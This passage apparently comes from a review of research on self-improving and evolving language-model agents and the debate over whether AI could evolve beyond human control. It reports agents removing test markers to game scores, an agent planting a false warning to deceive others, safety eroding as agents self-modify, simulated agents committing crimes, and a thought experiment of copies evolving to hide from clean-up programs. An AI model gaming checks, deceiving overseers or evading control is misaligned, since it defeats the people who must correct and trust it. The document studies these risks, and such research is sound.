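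When Wang and colleagues calculated the correlations, they left out the branch that contained the best descendant, so that the lineage score was not being used to predict itself. Some of the correlation may still reflect the number of attempts, because each system gives more children to the agents it rates highly, and the best of twenty descendants will usually beat the best of two by luck alone. An experiment that gave every agent the same number of descendants, whatever its rating, would remove this effect.

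Starting from the same agent, the method using the lineage score solved 56.7 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks, against 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. The reduction in computing time was much clearer, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231, though part of it came from running tests and edits in parallel.

A new agent has no descendants, so its lineage score is just its own score. The method is a good way to revise a forecast as a lineage grows, but it gives little warning of the first surprising descendant.

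### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step in which o1 proposes a change is fixed, and its instructions are specific to coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let this step evolve too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs the task and another that can rewrite the whole program, including itself.

They ran each version five times on two tasks outside coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to design the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The figures are medians on tasks that the agents had not practised:

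| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed rewriting part | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The zero scores on the paper task are misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and much of the early gain came from fixing this. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version could also be chance, but they reached that level without anyone adapting them.

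Zhang and colleagues also tested the rewriting part by itself. They took evolved hyperagents from these runs, froze the rewriting part, and let it produce new task-solvers for 50 iterations on a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain was 0.0 with the original rewriting part and 0.63 with the evolved ones. Moving only the evolved rewriting part to the new task gave 0.62, while moving only the evolved task-solver gave 0.10, so the hyperagents had mainly become better at making improvements.

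The hyperagents had evolved two features that help to explain this: they tracked scores across generations and kept notes for later agents. In one note, an agent wrote that a recent change had "over-corrected" the paper reviewer, which was now accepting 94 per cent of papers, and proposed stricter rules. Such notes could help someone monitor a run, since they describe the next change before it happens. But a model that invents test results can also write an inaccurate note, so a monitor would have to check the notes against the code.

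The main experiments kept the scoring and the choice of parents fixed, partly for safety, although preliminary experiments let agents modify how parents were chosen. The results also do not show that improvement speeds itself up, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When hyperagents continued to evolve on the mathematics task for 200 iterations, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

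Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, used a similar arrangement to evolve optimisation algorithms, some of which beat human designs on three classes of problem. One agent rewrote the algorithm, and a second rewrote both the first agent's instructions and its own. The second agent could also edit the algorithm directly, but it rarely did.

### Repeated runs and replications

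Final scores have been fairly repeatable across runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot, and the scores averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Five runs of hyperagents on the same kind of sample had a median score of 34 per cent, with a confidence interval from 30 to 38.

Results varied much more between runs when the search could get stuck. Without an archive, hyperagents had a median score of zero on the paper task, but the upper end of the interval was 0.56. Runs scored zero unless they solved the formatting problem, after which they could reach a respectable score.

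Two other groups have repeated the work with newer models:

| Repeated system | Model that took the tests | SWE-bench sample | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini for SWE-bench, a Qwen3 model for Polyglot | 40.0% to 53.3% | 20.3% to 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B | 68.3% to 73.3% | 50.8% to 77.9% |

The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, who worked from the published code, and the second from *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Both systems improved again, but the Darwin Gödel Machine gained less than half as much as in the original experiments. The reason is unclear because the models and the testing budget were different. Scaffolds may add less to better models on SWE-bench, where the unevolved agents now start far above the original 20 per cent. This isn't true of every benchmark, since the gain on Polyglot was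 27 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had evolved on Polyglot, and found that its 27-point gain there had clearly not carried over to two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, which is harder, it solved 13.3 per cent of the tasks, against 16.7 per cent for its unevolved ancestor, a drop small enough to be chance. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, it gained only 1.6 points.

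Their own system did better, reaching 93.2 per cent on Polyglot and 26.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. It differs mainly in what the agent sees before it edits its code. This may be its own attempts at two tasks, or its own and another lineage's attempts at the same task, rather than the record of one failure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to few independent runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

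There is less evidence on whether separate runs found similar changes. In the robot task, agents that had practised on walking were tested on getting the robot's body as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that made the robot jump, so their kind of solution was quite repeatable. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often produced rewards that only made it stand tall. The differing versions of the editing tool suggest that the code itself is less repeatable. Researchers could measure the overlap properly by sorting the changes from many runs into types, such as "finer editing" or "several attempts", and counting how often each type recurs.

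### When a language model supplies the variation

There is good reason to expect such recurrence, because a language model's proposals resemble changes that programmers have made before. The model reads the code and a record of failure before proposing a change, whereas copying errors in Avida don't depend on what the program needs. Ren and colleagues contrast language models with older self-improving systems, which had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or network weights.

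The effect on repeatability could be large. A program with 50 instructions, each of which can change into 25 others, has 1,250 possible single substitutions. If all are equally likely, two runs make the same first change about once in 1,250 attempts. If a language model instead proposes a finer editing tool half the time and each of five other features a tenth of the time, two runs begin with the same feature 30 per cent of the time (0.5<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>2</sup>).

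Even so, the chance that they add the same five features in the same order is only about 0.2 per cent if each step is as likely to match as the first. Runs may well end up with the same features but add them in different orders. It is therefore safer to forecast which features agents will eventually have than to forecast their next ten changes.

The evidence supports the argument only indirectly. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could still edit code after a substantial rewrite. That is a high rate, given that random changes nearly always break ordinary programs. But the comparison versions also relied on language models, so they don't show what random edits would have done. The models also ran at a setting that leaves their choices partly random.

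The source of variation can also change during a run, unlike Avida's copying errors. When the first agent made every change, 32.5 per cent of the children could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent when agents evolved their own editing tools. Hyperagents go further, because evolution can replace the whole procedure for proposing changes. Forecasts based on the first agent's proposals would therefore become increasingly outdated during a run.

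Developers could keep that picture up to date by asking the model for, say, 100 proposals from the same parent before it carries any out. This would take little compute compared with testing. The most common proposals would be a reasonable forecast of the next change, but developers could not tell from them which changes would raise the score.

Predictable variation can be a disadvantage because every run that uses the same model may repeat a mistake the model is prone to. Sakana AI reports that agents removed the markers in more than one case. Restarting with a new random seed is a poor way to prevent a shortcut that the model tends to propose.

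## Language-model agents that change during use

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent before it can become a parent. A self-evolving agent, which changes its own model, memory, tools or workflow as it operates, may go from one job to the next without being tested. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how such changes affect safety. They call a change "misevolution" when it is unintended and leads to undesirable or harmful results. Other researchers had built the systems they tested to get better at ordinary tasks, and nearly all the task scores rose.

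### Training on home-made tasks

In Absolute Zero, a language model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues gave harmful requests to four models before and after this training. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refused requests for malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, general | 64.0 to 59.5 | 75.4 to 69.2 | |
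| 14 billion, general | 64.8 to 57.0 | 78.2 to 70.8 | |
| 7 billion, coding | 70.5 to 63.5 | 82.1 to 72.7 | 31.3 to 0.6 |
| 14 billion, coding | 66.5 to 60.8 | 73.4 to 67.7 | 32.5 to 5.0 |

The first fall, on HarmBench, was a difference of 18 answers out of 400 and could be chance. All four models also did worse on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. On the malware test, RedCode-Gen, the smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

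The training data contained only harmless coding problems. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to improve at the task made the model less safe. They also trained the original model by ordinary imitation, using the correct solutions from the smaller coding model's training. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench fell to 52.25 per cent, lower than with the first method. So harmless data is enough to cause the damage, and the training method affects how much. But the two methods differ in more than the pressure they apply, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

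SEAgent, which operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, practises on tasks that grow harder as it improves. Its success rate in one code editor rose from 13.0 to 40.5 per cent. It completed something unsafe in 39.5 per cent of a set of 140 risky tasks before the practice and in 55.3 per cent afterwards. In one of the tasks, it first refused to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but did so after the practice.

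### A memory full of good ratings

An agent can also change while its model stays fixed, because notes from past jobs go into its instructions for later ones. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent called SE-Agent draw lessons from 50 software problems over three rounds. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malware beforehand and 54.4 per cent with the lessons in its instructions.

Some of that drop may come from the wording around the lessons, which told the agent to draw on successful strategies to complete the task. Refusal rates also depend on the set-up. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 46.3 per cent of these requests at the start of one experiment and 36.3 per cent at the start of another.

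A customer-service test shows how a memory can mislead even when every item in it looks harmless. These are four of the six records that the agent received:

| Customer's problem | Agent's action | Rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delayed | Refund | 100 |
| Item in the wrong colour | Refund | 95 |
| Discount code rejected | Explained that it had expired | 5 |
| Charged twice | Explained that one charge was a temporary hold | 20 |

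Each action is defensible. Refunds average 97.5 and explanations 12.5. When the next customer asks about the exchange policy, an agent that picks the action with the higher average issues a refund instead of answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this and cited the success rate of refunds as its reason.

The averages mislead because the two groups of customers had different problems. Refunds went to people with a faulty order, and explanations went to people who were hearing bad news. No record includes a customer's rating of an explanation they had asked for. Someone checking these four records one at a time would find no reason to delete any of them. The full memory favoured refunds more strongly because it also included a refund to someone who had only asked about returns, and a summary giving refunds a 99.5 per cent success rate.

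Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such cases, ten each in sales, service, medicine and finance, and tested seven models on them. No model gave an unsafe answer without a memory, but with one, unsafe answers in a typical run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a user reported being shot in the chest, Gemini suggested rest and steady breathing, because past users had rated advice to go to hospital poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance and explained why it was disregarding the ratings.

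Since the researchers wrote these memories by hand, the test measures how easily a skewed record sways a model, but not how often records become skewed. To examine that, they let a service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they abruptly got worse, so a safety assessment from round 50 would have been out of date within ten rounds. Between those two rounds, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

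That is a single sequence, and its customers were language models following instructions. The rating instructions that Shao and colleagues print are for a sales version. Customers following them give high marks only to an agent that lies about the product, which few real customers would do.

### Tools that the agent makes or borrows

Shao and colleagues tested the safety of tools written by agents, using 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file, and invited the agent to write a tool for it. The second was the same job with a hidden risk, such as an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the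 necessary checks.

The experiment shows that reused tools are often unsafe, but not that reuse made the agents worse. The figures have no baseline, and an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

Agents also rarely refused malicious code when turning other people's software into tools. The researchers made 371 infected samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. The highest refusal rate was 7.3 per cent, and two models refused only one sample each (0.27 per cent).

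### Choosing the best of three answers

The fourth route is the workflow, the order in which an agent calls its model and combines the results. AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, started from a single call to a model and ran for 20 iterations on short programming exercises. The winning workflow asked for three answers and then had the model choose among them. Accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent, but the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

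Nothing in this workflow mentions safety, and the model did not change. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step favoured the more complete answer, which for a malware request is the more harmful one. A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole drop in the refusal rate, from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. If each answer has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the choosing step takes any answer that isn't a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three answers are refusals, which has a chance of 0.363<sup>3</sup>, or 4.8 per cent. In practice the three answers to one request will tend to agree, so the match with 5.6 per cent is partly luck.

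### How much the remedies restored

For three routes, Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy and repeated the test:

| Route and remedy | Measure | Before | After change | With remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: extra training on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory: instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
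| Workflow: instruction to avoid unsafe answers when choosing | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The first recovery amounts to 13 answers out of 400, although it looks the best. On the hand-written memories, the instruction about references cut unsafe answers from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent on average, still far above the zero for models with no memory. The instruction did not reduce performance, as SE-Agent still solved 60 per cent of its coding problems.

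Warning agents to check borrowed tools for danger raised the refusal rate from 7.3 to 69.0 per cent for one model and from 2.7 to 68.5 per cent for another. But every project in the test was infected, so an agent that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. For tools that agents make themselves, the researchers propose a security scan and a second check at each reuse, but tested neither.

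The hand-written memory test was run three times. For the other routes, the evidence comes mostly from one evolved agent per starting model. It shows that safety often falls when agents change themselves, but gives little indication of how much the fall would vary if the same starting agent evolved again. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

### TerraLingua: notes that outlive their writers

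When many agents share a world, one agent's notes can change what the others do. In *TerraLingua*, 20 agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. Each needs food for energy and lives for at most 100 time steps. An agent can move, send messages, give or take energy, and spend energy to produce a child, which inherits its parent's personality scores with random changes. It can also leave an "artifact", a piece of text that stays on the grid for others to read, rewrite or destroy. In one artifact, an agent ordered all agents to report to a command hub, and agents responded in later artifacts with calls for independence. In another, an agent falsely warned that the south had little food, and wrote in its private reasoning that the purpose was to keep the others away.

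A separate language model scored the novelty of each new artifact from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier ones, and each score was the average of five attempts. The first greeting in a world could score 5 and the hundredth close to 0. The model also identified the earlier artifacts that each new one had built on, producing a family tree.

The researchers ran eight conditions with five random seeds each, for up to 3,000 steps or until everyone died. Six of them show what mattered most:

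| Condition | Average length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, agents see only the current step | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Instructions urge creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Instructions give only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot see artifacts after making them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

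Agents urged to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to look for food and died out. The fifth condition combined extra food with a longer view of the past, so its short runs do not by themselves show that extra food is harmful. Its runs were also shorter than those in the fourth condition, which had the same longer view without the extra food, but there were only five runs of each.

When food was plentiful, novelty was higher but accumulation was lower. In that condition, 1.06 per cent of artifacts scored above 4.2 for novelty, five times the share in the standard world, but the longest chains of artifacts built on one another averaged 102 steps, against 175 in the standard world. Chains also stayed short when agents could not see artifacts. This second condition works rather like the neutral shadow in Bedau and Packard's statistics, because artifacts still appear but their content cannot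 affect whether agents reuse them.

Runs under the same condition ended differently, and *TerraLingua* traces the differences to particular inventions and forms of organisation. The standard runs lasted 1,671 steps on average, which means that at least one of the five populations died out early. An observer could have predicted that a world whose agents were urged to be creative would collapse quickly, but would have found it much harder to predict the outcome of any one standard run.

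### Emergence World: five models, five outcomes

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared societies that differed only in the underlying model. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, live news and weather, and over 120 tools, some of which allowed theft, violence and arson. Every agent had the same written rules against these acts. The crime counts in the table come from the team's own summary, which IFLScience quotes. Fortune (2026) gives the same figures for Claude and Grok.

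| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

The Gemini and Grok agents both averaged about 46 crimes a day. Their totals differ widely because Grok's agents lasted fewer days. In the mixed world, the count rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest may reflect saturation or growing restraint. The summary that IFLScience quotes gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died.

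Claude's agents committed no crimes when they lived only among themselves, but they committed a few violent crimes in the mixed world, which they shared with agents running on other models. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. If that holds up, results from testing a model among its own copies will not transfer to a world it shares with other models.

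Repeated runs are needed to show whether the result is reliable, and accounts differ on whether they were done. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each set-up several times and that overall behaviour was consistent, but they show only one run of each. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin write in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) that each model was run only once. They rebuilt a smaller version of the town from the published prompts and logs, and ran it many times with a later Grok model. In three runs without enforcement, each lasting three simulated days, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. In a second study, five runs under the same rules had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes.

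The researchers tuned their town until it behaved like the violent Grok world, so these runs do not independently confirm the original. They are good evidence of how much runs of the same model can vary. The range was sixtyfold, so a single run per model cannot rank Gemini against Grok, although a gap as wide as 0 against 683 is harder to attribute to chance.

An agent called Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes in the second study. Its profile, taken from the original town, included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The apparent "violent society" may therefore reflect how one model interpreted one paragraph of instructions.

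### How much of this is evolution

The agents in Emergence World did not evolve in the sense used for Tierra or Avida, although the team behind it says they had time to "evolve" distinct personalities, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. No world gained a new agent, so nothing reproduced and no variant left more copies than another. The service agent that learned to give refunds was also a single agent with a growing file of notes. These are cases of learning or drift, so findings that depend on copying and competition do not apply to them. Those include findings about how fast a better variant takes over, how parasites spread through a population, and how a population compares with its neutral shadow.

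Other cases do involve selection. AFlow generates many workflows and keeps the one with the highest score. *TerraLingua* has both kinds of inheritance, since agents pass on personalities and rewrite one another's artifacts. Family trees and counts of what persists are as useful for these systems as they were for Geb.

The lesson about loopholes applies to all of these agents, because it requires only a process that keeps whatever raises a score. The service agent's changes raised its customer ratings through a loophole, much as Sims's simulated creatures scored well on average speed by growing tall and falling over. The result from Ofria's organisms applies more narrowly. The ones that stopped copying themselves in the test spread only after a test had deleted their rivals. A developer would recreate those conditions by wiping every memory that failed a safety check and copying the rest to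 new agents.

The finding about traits outside the score applies less well to language-model agents. In Avida, genome length was not under direct selection and changed in no consistent direction. Safety was not part of the score in Absolute Zero either, but it fell in all four models. So a trait outside the score can change in a consistent direction, perhaps because the training that raises the score also affects it. Forecasters can use this because the direction of change is easier to predict than its size.

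Replay experiments need only a saved state, so they work even for agents that don't reproduce. For an agent whose model is fixed, that state can be as small as a file of notes, and a rerun takes a few dozen conversations. Researchers could restart the service agent 50 times from its state at round 50, with new customers each time. If 40 of the reruns ended in the refund habit, the cause would be the rating scheme or what the agent had already stored. If only two did, the customer with the unreasonable request would be a better explanation.

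## The dispute over evolvable AI and control of its reproduction

Most of the language-model agents that changed during use could not reproduce. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels consider what might happen if they could. They argue that AI systems may soon evolve by natural selection and that people would then struggle to control them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that people still decide which AI systems to copy, much as farmers decide which cows to breed.

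### What would make AI evolvable

The paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, calls AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The evolving unit need not be a whole model. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists other candidates from the paper, including prompts, adapters (small add-ons that change how a large model behaves) and merges, which combine the parameters of several models.

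Such systems could evolve in ways that animals cannot. An agent could build what it has learned into its descendants, or copy working code from an unrelated system. It could also predict which changes would help instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. The paper therefore predicts that AI will evolve much faster than living things do.

In a breeder scenario, people set the goals and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario they do neither, and the variants that reproduce most successfully spread. The Tierra simulation, where parasites evolved although nobody rewarded them, is a small and safely enclosed example of an ecosystem scenario.

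The paper gives two reasons why breeding might turn into an ecosystem. One is that AI breeders select for intelligence, and a system that gets better at solving problems may also get better at escaping control. A farmer, by contrast, can select cows for milk without making them better at opening gates.

The other reason is that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and ten of them have a change that hides them from a clean-up program. The program removes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones, which leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and ten hidden ones. The population then grows back to a million in the same proportions. A second clean-up leaves about 990 ordinary copies and 9,900 hidden ones. After the population has grown back, a third clean-up removes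 only about 9 per cent of it.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". The supporting example assumes that the clean-up program never changes and that a variant able to evade it already exists or soon appears.

### What digital evolution can support

According to the paper's abstract, selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation" in ecosystem scenarios. The paper relies partly on Tierra, and on Avida experiments in which competition between hosts and parasites repeatedly produced more complex functions.

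Parasites evolved repeatedly in Tierra, which supports this as a forecast of the kinds of behaviour that might evolve. It is weaker evidence of how often parasites would appear in other systems, because Tierran programs could run their neighbours' code. Isolating programs from one another removes that opportunity, but Avida's organisms, which have separate memory, still evolved parasites once researchers gave them a way to interact.

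The blog post *Evolving AI* (2026) describes the outcome of such evolution as essentially impossible to predict, but adds that selfishness is the most predictable thing about it. Both statements can be true, because an observer may expect some variant to take resources from others without being able to predict which resource it will take, or how.

A system could cause harm without being very intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but manipulates the behaviour of mammals. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, similarly argued that robots with the intelligence of animals could be dangerous, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

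*Evolvable AI* makes more cautious claims about the present. The Brighter Side of News reports that the paper describes catastrophe as less likely under breeding than in an ecosystem. It also identifies two thresholds that AI has yet to cross, because people still maintain the systems and deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution.

### Dogs, cows and Darwinian spaces

The argument began with a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, much like Dennett's, are variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Hendrycks argued that competition between AI companies would meet all three. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he concluded that it would favour AI systems that deceive and seek power.

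Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient, which is not what Hendrycks predicts. The conditions are not enough to predict which traits will spread, because they do not specify who or what does the selecting.

To describe the difference, Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space is a feature of an evolving population, and populations can be more or less typically Darwinian on each one. The dimensions most relevant to AI are these:

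| Feature | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and recombination | Perhaps copying errors, but largely deliberate design |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, with some systems designed afresh |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Features also spread between unrelated systems |
| Choice of survivors | No one plans it | People choose, with some foresight |

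Boudry and Friederich consider the last feature the most important. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, AI is domesticated. They stress that this does not make it safe, since an army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the third feature, sharing between lineages. Boudry and Friederich argue that sharing weakens natural selection because it becomes unclear which lineage a success belongs to. *Evolvable AI* compares it to the exchange of genes between bacteria, which lets drug resistance spread quickly between species. The bacterial example is the better guide to the speed of evolution, because evolution that is less typically Darwinian can still be fast, and a borrowed change can reach many lineages before anyone has traced its origin.

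*The Selfish Machine?* also challenges the idea that competition must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. The comparison works only where customers can see the harm, as they can with a plane crash. Someone who buys an AI system's answers may never find out that some are wrong.

### Many breeders and one small market

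*Evolvable AI* argues that some current research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem, and discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry responds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. He is right about this system, since its agents could not change the benchmarks or the rules for choosing parents.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy, are a harder case. The paper argues that when users, hobbyists and competitors all select variants, the process looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that it still looks like farming, because thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan. He adds that different breeders want different things, so AI should evolve in many directions instead of converging on one selfish type.

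This argument is good when preferences differ, but some are nearly universal. If almost everyone prefers cheaper agents, thousands of separate choices push in the same direction, as does anything else that makes agents cheaper.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced an effect of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. For 25 rounds, they gave 20 language-model agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

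One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged one unit for each token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step, and did not penalise mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, the system replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, the system replaced two agents at random in every round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each:

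| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Selection was so strong because of the prices. In the token market, an agent had to average no more than 100 tokens to break even. One that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. With fines, an agent had to answer 80 per cent of the problems correctly to break even.

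Accuracy fell in the token market because agents that worked through the steps were more accurate but used more tokens. The market did not reward wrong answers themselves. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents had no information about the prices or bankruptcy and no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned this. The change in the neutral condition could be chance, but if rewriting tends to improve accuracy, selection in the token market was strong enough to reverse that tendency.

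Pilgrim and colleagues controlled every part of reproduction, so this was breeding in Boudry's sense. The agents it produced were useless at the job, though they did not seek power or resist control. This shows that people can control reproduction and still get a trait they do not want. In a real market, customers who checked the answers would stop paying for them. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the problem mainly where nobody can check the answers, or nobody does.

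The result was also quite repeatable, as every run with token charges ended with lower accuracy than every run with fines. Across all conditions, the correlation between an agent's accuracy and its token use was 0.82, so a developer who had measured it at the start could have predicted the direction of the change. Measuring which traits vary together is therefore a useful precaution before choosing what to reward, though it misses links with traits that nobody measured.

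### Whether selection for intelligence weakens control

Boudry answers the argument about intelligence by saying that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. On this view, a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that skill does not automatically produce such a desire. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, so getting better at chess does not help it get round restrictions on its computer. A coding agent's skills include finding faults in software and running commands, which would help. Selection for coding could therefore make escape easier even if it did not make an agent more likely to attempt it.

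*Evolvable AI* also warns that AI systems can already deceive people, which makes it harder to select the safe ones. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. In biology, a deceptive trait spreads because it helps its carrier leave more offspring, but a deployed model gains nothing from misleading a user, and laboratories that notice deception train against it.

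Whether an agent's deception is real or apparent matters little to someone deciding which agents to copy, because a false report of success can lead to more copies of the agent either way. The Avida programs that stopped copying themselves in Ofria's test appeared deceptive, though they had no desires.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) examines a case where deception does bring more copies. In this model, AI programs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor receives. Fitness need not rise, because programs might design worse and worse successors. But it approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy that produces only further copies of itself.

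Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. If the most capable program can score 60 points through capability alone and the best deception adds 20, the population's fitness approaches 80 points, with both capability and deception at their maximum. The proof assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, and the model leaves out communication between AI systems and any change in how people respond.

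Laboratories' efforts to remove deceptive models would change how much a model gains from deception. If a successful deception gains a model 20 points and a detected one loses it 100, deception benefits the model on average only when evaluators detect fewer than one in six attempts. Harris's result applies below that detection rate, and Boudry's argument holds above it. Even above that rate, selection favours forms of deception that evaluators detect less often, so a laboratory cannot assume that its detection rate will stay the same.

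Harris suggests selecting by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, but agents could still be rewarded for exploiting a fault in the test, as one did when it removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers.

### Failures too rare to see

In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their visible behaviour, or "phenotype", and may miss rare catastrophic failures.

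Suppose an agent fails catastrophically once in every 100,000 uses. The chance that 1,000 independent tests all miss the failure is:

(1 − 1/100,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.99

Suppose an agent fails once in every 100,000 uses, and its developer tests it 1,000 times. The developer will miss the failure about 99 per cent of the time. If people use the agent a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, the developer needs about 300,000 tests. Testing 50 new variants to this standard would take 15 million. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use.

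Boudry accepts that developers may no longer understand how AI systems work inside, and that this carries some risk. But he points out that dog breeders selected on visible traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Boudry and Friederich had already made this comparison in *The Selfish Machine?*, where they described opaque AI as a return to an older style of engineering.

The comparison shows that breeding can succeed without an understanding of the mechanism, but not that breeders can detect rare failures. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The scale of the harm also differs, because a dog with a rare and dangerous temperament is one animal, whereas a developer can run a million copies of an AI agent with the same hidden fault.

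Selecting for good average results does not solve this problem. If a program is usually worth 1 unit of benefit but one program in 100,000 causes a million units of damage, the average program is worth about −9 units. Harris argues more generally that when the possible damage has no limit, a population can reach the highest possible fitness and still have a disastrous expected outcome.

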